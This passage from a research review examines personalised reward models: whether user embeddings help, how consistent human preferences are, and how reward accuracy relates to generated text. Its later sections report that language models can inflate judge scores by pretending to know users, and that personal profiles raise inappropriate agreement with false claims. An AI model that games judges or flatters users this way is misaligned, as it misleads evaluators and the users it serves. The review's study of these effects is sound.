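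He and colleagues put more weight on the verdicts where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged the pair. Their model scored about 36% on these. Always predicting the majority verdict would score zero, but random guessing would score 33%, so the result is weaker evidence than the comparison with zero implies. They also found that the model departed from the majority more often when the annotator did. This could happen even if the model knew nothing about the annotator, because some pairs are hard to judge and both people and models are more likely to disagree on them. The swap test is more convincing because it compares predictions for the same pairs.

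The experiment gives some reason to think that real people's judgements contain individual information that RBD did not find. It does not show which difference between the two studies matters. In this experiment, the judge model read the examples as text, annotators could give neutral judgements, and half of the versions included spoken explanations. Adding the explanations to the judgements raised average accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, but even without explanations, a person's own examples gave higher accuracy than other people's.

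### Positive results with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues' study with volunteers and Nam and colleagues' experiment with user summaries for GPT-4o both gave encouraging results, but neither included a swap test. SynthesizeMe came closer to running a removal test, and found that its personas barely improved a trained reward model.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, report larger gains. Their method uses the same form of reward as LoRe and adds training data from answers that nobody has judged:

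1. The model first trains on each user's own choices. A penalty keeps the average of the two scores in every pair close to zero. Without it, one pair might score 101 and 100 and another 1 and 0, so the rejected answer in the first pair would outrank the chosen answer in the second. With it, scores are easier to compare across prompts.
2. For each user, PerSPL fits a curve that turns a score into the probability that an answer with that score was one the user chose. The curve can rise or stay level, but never fall.
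3. The model scores a shared pool of unjudged answers for each user. On the real datasets, it treats an answer as liked if the curve gives it a probability above 80%, and as disliked if the probability is below 20%. It ignores the rest.
4. Training starts again from scratch with both the real choices and these guesses, and the cycle repeats.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, with 20 known and 20 new users, and on Chatbot Arena, with 19 of each. New users supplied 50 choices on TL;DR and 12 on Chatbot Arena. The table shows TL;DR results with 100 training choices per known user.

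| Method | TL;DR, known users | TL;DR, new users | Chatbot Arena, known users | Chatbot Arena, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 64.5% | 64.6% | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| Shared reward, trained on these data | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| LoRe | 65.3% | 68.4% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 70.0% | 69.8% | 80.7% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL, users' own choices only | 69.5% | 69.7% | | |
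| PerSPL | 70.7% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

PerSPL came first in every column and beat the shared reward by 2.7 to 7.5 points. If that margin came from the users' weights, it would be strong evidence against RBD's conclusion.

But the shared reward may be too weak a baseline to show this. Training on these data should have taught it what people generally like, yet it beat the base reward model in only one of the four columns. In the RBD experiments, a shared direction gained about three points over the base model. The shared reward's accuracy for known TL;DR users also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and it had no access to the unjudged answers in this comparison.

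Training settings can also produce gaps of this size. The version of PerSPL trained only on users' own choices has the same form of reward and the same kind of user weights as LoRe, and neither model uses the unjudged answers. This version still scored 4.2 points higher than LoRe for known TL;DR users, so a gap between PerSPL and the shared reward doesn't necessarily come from the user weights.

The samples are also small, with 38 or 40 users in each dataset. Xu and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from the differences between five training runs, so the intervals measure how much the result varies between runs, but not how well it would hold for other users.

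PerSPL's main ablations vary the penalty and the unjudged answers but keep each user's weights. On both real datasets, PerSPL has only two basis rewards, and a user's two weights sum to one, so each user's vector contains a single free number. The weights could easily be tested, without retraining, by replacing that number with the average across users and then with another user's.

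## What can choices between two answers reveal about what a person wants?

A user embedding can predict only what is stable in a person's choices. When people split evenly between two answers, they may each hold a firm view or be nearly undecided. Asking the same people again shows which is true.

### Lasting disagreement and inconsistency

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, derive a simple identity for this. Count a choice of answer A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Someone who chooses A with probability p then has an average choice of m = 2p − 1. Let μ be the average of m across the population and τ its variance, so that τ measures how much people lastingly differ on this pair. The identity is

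D_diff − D_same = τ/2

where D_diff is the probability that two random people disagree, and D_same is the probability that one person, asked twice, gives two different answers.

The product of two choices is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so its average is 1 − 2D, where D is the probability of disagreement. For two random people, the average product is μ². For one person asked twice, it is m², which averages μ² + τ over the population. Therefore D_diff = (1 − μ²)/2 and D_same = (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

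Suppose half the people choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Their values of m are 0.6 and −0.6, so μ = 0 and τ = 0.36. Two people picked at random disagree 50% of the time, while a person who repeats the task changes their choice 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The difference is 18 percentage points, which equals τ/2.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | τ | Best shared model | Best personal model |
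|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 20% | 50% | 32% | 0.36 | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone chooses A 80% of the time | 32% | 32% | 0 | 80% | 80% |

Barreto and colleagues' bound favours collecting one comparison from each rater, but this doesn't reveal τ, so it can't distinguish the first two populations. Self-consistency alone doesn't show that a personal model would help. People in the last row are as self-consistent as those in the first, but they all tend to prefer the same answers, so a personal model has nothing to add.

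Estimating τ takes a fair number of repeated judgments. If 100 people from the mixed population judged the pair twice, the estimate of 0.36 would have a standard error of about 0.09. The identity also assumes that the second choice is independent of the first, given the person's preference. People who remember their first choice and repeat it to be consistent will inflate the estimate of τ.

If people with no preference have to choose and do so at random, their choices look exactly like those of people with inconsistent preferences. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" option measures how common people with no preference are, and that combining this option with repeated questions separates all the cases. They propose personalising if τ is high and few people are undecided, asking for more information if many are undecided, and otherwise treating disagreement as noise. They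 tested this rule only on synthetic data built to match their proofs.

A high τ doesn't guarantee a useful user embedding, because τ describes a single pair. Two people might always disagree about one lasagne recipe, but that might not predict how they would disagree about a tenancy question. A user embedding is useful only if the differences between people carry over from one pair to another. The null results on real datasets could therefore mean that people are inconsistent, or that their lasting differences don't carry over in a form the models can use.

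### How often people repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly measures how consistently people choose between chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The same language model had written both, but it had access to notes about the participant for only one. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

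A self-agreement rate of 68% limits the accuracy of any model of these people to somewhere between 68% and 80%, depending on how their consistency varies across pairs. The limit is highest when people are equally consistent on every pair. In the example above, a person who chooses A 80% of the time agrees with themselves 68% of the time, and a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. In the worst case, people always repeat their choice on 36% of the pairs and flip a coin on the rest. Their self-agreement is again 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%, which is also the highest accuracy any model can reach.

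The measurement is rough because 75 comparisons give a margin of error of about 11 points, and probably more since only ten people took part. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changed judgements may have been changes to a tie rather than reversals. Still, the result suggests that the models in earlier sections that predict 60% to 70% of real people's choices may be much closer to the achievable maximum than to 100%. Finding out how close would require repeated judgements on the same datasets.

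In the same study, a reward model with one set of weights for all participants predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices by people who were not in its training data. That is almost the rate at which participants repeated such choices themselves.

Annotators also gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, according to a finding cited in *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement. But models can also fail to predict individuals because they miss stable differences between people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) used repeated survey answers to divide people's deviations from the average answer into a stable part (61.2% of the variance) and noise (38.8%). Language models that stood in for the respondents explained only 5.28% of the variance, or about 9% of the stable part, so most of the variance they missed was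 stable.

Inconsistency can also have different causes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for PRISM participants who had scored an identical prompt and answer more than once. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the content gave no basis for a stable opinion in 25 of these, and that the person could reasonably have judged the answer in more than one way in another 14. These cases don't show how often people are inconsistent, because only large differences were selected. Scores can also change without reversing which of two answers a person prefers.

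Even annotators who choose with perfect consistency may disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Their lasting disagreement would raise τ, although clearer instructions might remove it.

### The same choice for different reasons

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator is, which objective they are applying, circumstances such as the date, and random errors of judgement.

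"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward fitted to choices pooled from people with different preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another one. This can differ from the ranking by average benefit. In the paper's example, a college admissions chatbot learns from students who mostly have high incomes and don't want information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. To use invented values, suppose this information is worth 0 to the 80% with high incomes and 10 to the rest, while other content is worth 1 to everyone. The grant information has the higher average value, 2 against 1, but loses 80% of the comparisons.

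Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that hidden context may matter, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be lasting differences between people or one person's inconsistency.

Choices between two answers can't show which of two features a person wants if the chosen answer always has more of both. Suppose a user compares eight pairs of answers, and each time chooses the one that scores one point higher on both brevity and directness. A reward model with a weight of 1 on brevity and 0 on directness explains these choices as well as a model with the reverse weights. The two models make different predictions when a short, evasive answer is paired with a long, direct one, and each leads by one point on its own feature. With a logistic model of choice, the brevity weights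 give the short answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and the directness weights give it 27%. More pairs like the first eight would not show which weights are right.

A well-chosen question could distinguish between the two explanations, but not if the real reason for the user's choices is missing from the data. For example, the user may have made all eight choices on a phone and want longer answers at a desk. The vector would then fit those eight choices but mispredict what the user wants at a desk.

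Evidence from another task suggests that people can make the same judgement for different reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators judged how two sentences were logically related and explained their decisions. On about 13% of items, annotators who gave the same label had understood the text differently.

### Stance and wording in text embeddings

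Many methods start by converting text into an embedding, which can mix up what a person thinks with how they phrase it. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) studies this problem in online deliberation, where people write their own opinions and rate other people's statements. An encoder passes the paper's test if it places a participant's text closer to a statement the participant rated higher than to one they rated lower.

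The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The difference between the two similarities has two parts:

similarity margin = stance part + wording part

In ordinary data, people who agree often use similar words, which makes it hard to separate the effect of opinion from that of wording. GPT-4o therefore rewrote participants' opinions in two versions, one that kept the opinion but changed the words and one that kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. In one example, the reversed version was more similar to the original (0.87) than the version with the same opinion was (0.82).

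The encoders were then trained on synthetic examples of this kind, covering other political and social issues. Wording is misleading in these examples, so the encoders learn to rely on it less. Training has to stop early, or the encoders would learn to treat similar wording as a sign of disagreement.

| Encoder | Real ratings, before | Real ratings, after | Rewritten opinions, before | Rewritten opinions, after |
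|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

The gains on real ratings are much smaller than those on the rewritten test opinions, but they are the better guide to practical value because the same rewriting instructions produced both the training examples and the test opinions. After training, two of the encoders still chose the reversed opinion most of the time.

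A second fix needs ratings on the same topic. It leaves the encoder unchanged and learns a linear map that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers, so that the distance between two reduced embeddings predicts the ratings. With sentence-T5-XL, this method was 77.6% accurate on real ratings and 81.1% on rewritten opinions, so the original embedding already contained much of the information about stance. It needed only about 50 labelled comparisons per topic to outperform the retrained encoder. Some of this accuracy could come from learning which statements are popular, and replacing each participant's text with another participant's would show how much.

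### Asking people for their reasons

Another way to find out why someone made a choice is to ask. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this in conversation, using GPT-3.5:

1. The participant comments on a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour.
2. The language model guesses which features the participant is using and suggests others. The participant responds, and can revise their earlier comments if they have changed their mind.
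3. The system picks the example it is least certain about and asks for a judgement and an explanation.
4. The whole conversation becomes the input to a language model that judges new examples for that person.

In the first study, 21 participants judged whether an agent gathering apples among other agents behaved respectfully. In the second, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do when every option might harm someone. Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 scenarios. The baseline used examples and explanations but not the reflective dialogue.

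| Model | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network, one per person | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network, pooled labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two labels so that guessing scores 50%. The neural networks trained on 30 labels per person, while the conversations covered four to six examples. Dialogue therefore made efficient use of examples where people disagreed about what respect meant, but ordinary labels worked better in the car study, where people agreed more.

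Between them, the participants used 12 features to judge respect. One considered only whether the agent stayed in its own area, while three others used seven features each. The weak agreement between their labels can't show that these differences last, because nobody labelled the same scenario twice. The advantage of personal over pooled networks is better evidence that they do, at least within one session.

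Reflection may also change the preference it is meant to measure. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their definition of respect, and seven of the 21 went back to revise their comments. All the test labels came after the dialogue, which favours the model that had read it. Part of the 9-point gain could therefore come from the system influencing people, and part from the extra information in the conversation. Collecting labels both before and after the dialogue would help separate these effects. A revised preference may be just as genuine, since people may endorse a considered definition more than their first reaction.

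Stated reasons can also be wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. They couldn't see the two answers side by side while explaining, so the result may partly reflect poor memory for the text. But a system that treated those explanations as accurate would have learned to prefer the answer the person rejected.

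## Does a more accurate personal reward produce better answers, and at what cost?

A personalised reward model's accuracy measures how well it predicts which existing answers a user prefers. Users of a product see newly generated answers, so a more accurate reward helps them only if it changes what the language model writes and they like the change.

### From a score to an answer

Best-of-N sampling applies the reward at the end, to complete answers, while reward-guided decoding applies it throughout. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, guided decoding takes the tokens that the language model considers most likely and computes

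score(token) = language model's score + w · r(x, text so far + token, z_u)

It adds the highest-scoring token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The weight w controls how easily the reward can change the language model's choice of token. Developers can also train the language model itself with the user's vector as an input, as P-RLHF does.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that only guided decoding is practical for large numbers of users, because fine-tuning a model for each user costs too much and best-of-N is too slow. But they also tested a single language model that takes the user's vector as input, which avoids separate fine-tuning for each user.

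A reward model can rank pairs accurately and still guide decoding badly. It is trained on finished answers, but guided decoding uses it to score partial answers, some only a few words long. The result also depends on the size of the rewards, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose the language model's scores for two tokens are −1 and −2, and their rewards are 0.2 and 0.5. With a reward weight of w = 1, the totals are −0.8 and −1.5, so the first token scores higher. Multiplying all rewards by ten would leave the ranking of every pair of answers unchanged, but the totals would become 1 and 3, and the second token would score higher.

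Best-of-N avoids these two problems because it compares finished answers and uses only their ranking. But a larger N gives a flawed reward model more chances to pick an answer that it overrates. In experiments by Ma, Zhang and Zhao, one general reward model chose worse texts as the number of candidates grew. On scholarly writing, the ROUGE-L score of its choices was 0.038 lower with 64 candidates than with one. The ranking network they trained for the task improved with more candidates on all nine datasets, although the earlier swap test suggests that little of this improvement came from information about the user.

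### Accurate rewards and the text they produce

To find out where accuracy gets lost, Rezk and colleagues introduced policy accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher when the language model's likelihood is combined with the reward, as in guided decoding. If this share is no higher than with the likelihood alone, the reward isn't helping.

On TL;DR, LoRe's reward was 82.6% accurate and its policy accuracy was 81%, compared with 62% to 65% for the language model alone. Most other personalised rewards did no better than the language model. Rezk and colleagues describe these users as having binary stylistic preferences, so a rule may have generated their choices, as in Li and colleagues' version of the same data.

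On PRISM, which uses real people's choices, the shared reward was 77.9% accurate and the personalised ones were between 52.8% and 74.3% accurate. VPL was less accurate than the shared reward, but its policy accuracy was up to 66.4%, compared with 64.5% for the shared reward. Rezk and colleagues call this a complete inversion of the ranking. The evidence is too weak to support that, since VPL's policy accuracy was slightly below the shared reward's with the two larger language models. The published percentages also fit a test set of 139 pairs, which would give each a standard error of about four points.

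Policy accuracy still concerns existing answers. The Pref-LaMP dataset, built from researchers' abstracts and titles, also tests new text. For each abstract, the chosen answer is the author's own title, and the rejected one is another author's title for a similar abstract. The language model then writes its own title, and ROUGE-1 measures how much its wording overlaps with the author's title, on a scale from 0 to 100.

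| Language model | No personalisation | Shared reward | Best personalised reward | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

The last column shows the results of placing relevant past examples in the prompt, without using a reward. This beat the best reward by 1.7 and 2.9 points with the two larger language models, less than the 3 to 5 points reported in the paper's abstract. It did worse than the rewards with the two smaller models.

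Personalising the reward made practically no difference at any size, and neither did its accuracy. With the largest language model, LoRe's reward was 65.6% accurate and the shared reward 85.0%, but the titles scored 46.0 with both. Rezk and colleagues summarise such comparisons with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the methods in the same order, −1 if they rank them in reverse and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1, τ was −0.11 to −0.15. Policy accuracy was no better a guide to ROUGE-1, with a τ of −0.02 to −0.16. On TL;DR, τ between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31. If each of about ten methods counts once, the standard error is roughly 0.25, so none of these values rules out a moderate relationship.

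Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the failure. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewards with accuracies of 66%, 67% and 85% all led to the same score of 45.5, so the gain over the unguided model may come from the decoding procedure rather than from anything the rewards learned. A run with a constant reward would test this. In Pref-LaMP, the rejected title also belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often identify it by its subject without using any information about the author. An accurate reward may therefore have learned which titles fit an abstract, which the language model could already do.

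The study gives a clearer reason to be wary of letting a reward model grade text it helped to produce. The shared reward scored 99.9% of the titles from the largest language model as improved, but ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point.

Ma and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They found that accuracy on *Personalized RewardBench* correlates more closely with the results of best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning than accuracy on earlier benchmarks does.

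### PReF's test with human readers

In a study of PReF, 28 volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, focused on science and technology. They didn't know which comparisons were used to learn their preferences and which were used for evaluation. They could also choose neither answer, which counted as a tie.

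In PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4o, so they used a form of best-of-N. They started with GPT-4o's one-paragraph answer and generated a large pool of revisions, each with randomly drawn attributes such as "concise" or "humorous". The reward model then selected the revision that best fitted the volunteer's weights. This task was much easier for the reward model than guided decoding, because the candidates differed in the qualities it had learned to score and it ranked finished answers, as in training.

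Revision itself could also explain the win rate. Every personalised answer had gone through a revision that the default answer had not, and revision may improve an answer for most readers. Comparing the personalised answers with randomly selected revisions would have tested this.

In the breakdown by person, which covers 25 participants instead of 28, some preferred the personalised answer almost every time while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their features covered too few attributes to improve answers for everyone.

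### Judges that reward the appearance of personalisation

Human studies are slow and expensive, so most researchers have a judge model compare the answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict people's ratings of personalised answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Much stronger judge models such as GPT-5.4 did about as well. The trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how well any single judge can predict their ratings.

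Judge models can also be fooled. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had language models answer 100 prompts without any information about a user. In one condition, they told the models to write as if they knew the user well. The judge model gpt-oss-120b then rated the answers, nominally from 1 to 10.

| Writer and instruction | Overall quality | Personalisation, no user profile | Personalisation, random persona | Sign-balanced score |
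|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-27B, none | 8.06 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 5.52 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, "as if it knows the user" | 6.46 | 8.89 | 1.78 | 5.42 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, warm style | 7.62 | 3.92 | 1.10 | 5.48 |
| Qwen-3.5-0.8B, none | 4.98 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 5.40 |

Pretending to know the user raised the personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89, even though the judge rated the answers worse overall. Giving the judge a persona to check against reduced this effect, but pretending still doubled the score. One average, 0.81, is below the stated scale, so the judge apparently gave some zeros. The larger model also scored higher than the smaller one on personalisation, although neither had any information about the user.

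Their remedy is to make the connection between users and preferences arbitrary. Each simulated user has a way of writing, such as enthusiastically, recorded in a vector a_u. A hidden random matrix C determines what such a user wants from an answer:

p_u = C a_u

Entry j of p_u is positive if the user wants quality j, such as persuasiveness, and negative if they want to avoid it. The judge only rates how strongly answer y has each quality, J_j(y), and the reward is

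Σ_j p_u,j · J_j(y)

The signs in C are random, and Spohn and colleagues average the results over ten such matrices. Suppose the judge overrates persuasiveness and gives every answer an 8 for it. An answer then scores 8 if enthusiastic users want persuasion with a strength of 1, and −8 in an equally likely matrix where they want to avoid it just as strongly. A model that ignores the user therefore has an expected reward of 0, however biased the judge is, and wins half of its head-to-head comparisons.

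The last column of the table uses the same idea on the original scale. Each score s has a 50% chance of being replaced by 11 − s, so the expected score is (s + 11 − s)/2 = 5.5, the midpoint. All four sets of answers scored close to 5.5, including those written as if the model knew the user.

To beat this baseline, a method must learn from the training users' feedback which writing styles go with which preferences. The most successful method, routing, uses a classifier to predict a user's strongest preference from two past prompts, then gives the language model a matching instruction. With Qwen-3.5-27B, it won 64% of untied comparisons, while a version given the true preference won 74%. Routing won 69% when it used four past prompts. A user embedding used as a soft prompt, tested only with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, won 50%, the same as ignoring the user. Spohn and colleagues partly attribute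 this result to the frozen text encoder, whose embeddings reflect topics more than style.

APM's users are all simulated, and its arbitrary mappings remove any associations that hold among real people. For example, if people who write formally tend to like formal answers, a method that uses this tendency scores no higher on APM for it.

### Gains from disagreement, and losses in safety and reasoning

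*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight approaches, two of them without personalisation, on three datasets. The personalised approaches included a separate reward model for each user, a shared model that receives the user's ID as text, VPL, retrieved examples, and a reward model with learned user embeddings, based on Li and colleagues' work. Another was group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains a small network to predict a person's preferences from examples of their choices.

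The table gives accuracy with the largest training sets. The P-SOUPS users are simulated and have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The PersonalLLM "users" here are eight existing reward models.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Shared reward | Separate models | User embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
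| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

The gain from user embeddings fell from 37 points for the simulated users in P-SOUPS to 4 points for the real annotators. Disagreement between users can't fully explain the drop, because the simulated users are also perfectly consistent, which the annotators presumably are not.

Average accuracy does not show which users benefit from a personal reward. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority on only a third of the pairs. The shared reward predicted 35% of this user's choices, user embeddings 57% and a separate model 71%. VPL had the same accuracy as the shared reward for each of the eight users, as one would expect if its decoder ignored the vector.

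For new PersonalLLM users, GPO scored 83% after 30 choices, compared with 74% for the shared reward.

To measure any loss of general ability from personalisation, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and fine-tuned it on the same datasets. They then tested it on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better, for example because it refuses a dangerous request.

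| Reward model | P-SOUPS, safety | P-SOUPS, reasoning | PersonalLLM, safety | PersonalLLM, reasoning | TL;DR, safety | TL;DR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Shared reward | 70% | 58% | 83% | 75% | 87% | 83% |
| Shared, with user ID | 70% | 54% | 83% | 75% | 93% | 83% |
| Separate models | 82% | 77% | 88% | 83% | 93% | 84% |

Dong and colleagues call these losses a "personalization tax" and warn of a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks. But the shared reward model, which is not personalised, lost more than the separate models in every column, so most of the losses seem to come from fine-tuning on these preferences. The shared model may lose more because it learns from contradictory choices, or because it trains on more of the data. The figures describe a reward model's judgements, and the experiment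 did not test whether a chatbot trained on those judgements would write less safe answers.

Spohn and colleagues measured the language model's own performance and also found losses. With routing, Qwen-3.5-27B's accuracy fell by 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 10.5 points on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. On questions that test for age stereotypes, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 78.8%. The baseline was the same model without personalisation, so these losses can be attributed more directly to the style instructions chosen for a user.

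### Reinforcing a user's views

A user's profile can make a language model too agreeable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 language models using synthetic users and messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement, for example with a false claim. Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different persona also raised it, whereas long analytical text lowered it slightly, so some of the effect comes from personal context of any kind.

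The debates in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) followed a similar pattern. Personal information made models more open to the user's opinion, but neutral text did not. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), however, memory profiles didn't increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout.

All these experiments put text about the user in the prompt, and none used a personalised reward model. The choices used to train reward models show only a weak general preference for agreement. In Community Alignment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 15.8% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 14.3%. In Chatbot Arena, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%.

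A personalised reward could still learn to strongly favour agreement from a user who keeps choosing answers that flatter their views. This could happen whether the user likes being agreed with or finds those answers more accurate, because the choices alone don't show which is true. Dong and colleagues warn that personalised systems could create filter bubbles and deepen political polarisation. Spohn and colleagues think the risk is lower when a system adapts only its style. These are arguments rather than findings, as none of the studies followed people over time to see whether their opinions changed.

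### What a stored vector could give away

A user vector may reveal private information even though nobody can read it directly. Anyone who has both the vector and the reward model can score two answers to a political question and see which one the model predicts the user will prefer. Someone who knows the religion of a few hundred users could also train a classifier to guess it from other users' vectors. The work described here doesn't measure how well either attack would work on a personalised reward model.

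The measured leaks come from related systems. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier attacks that recovered private attributes from the user vectors of recommendation systems. Its own experiments identified items from their embeddings, which could help re-identify users.

A personalised answer can also reveal information to someone who never sees the vector. In *InferPriv* (2026), assistants with access to a user's profile handled routine messages. Recipients could infer private attributes from clues in the replies more often than the replies stated them outright, by an average of 16.8 percentage points across five models. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the leak but did not stop it.

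One defence is to keep the profile on the user's own device. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), a server proposes text without seeing the profile, and a model on the device modifies that text. This added little leakage, but an attacker could already make much of the inference from the query alone (55%), and protecting the stored profile would not prevent that.
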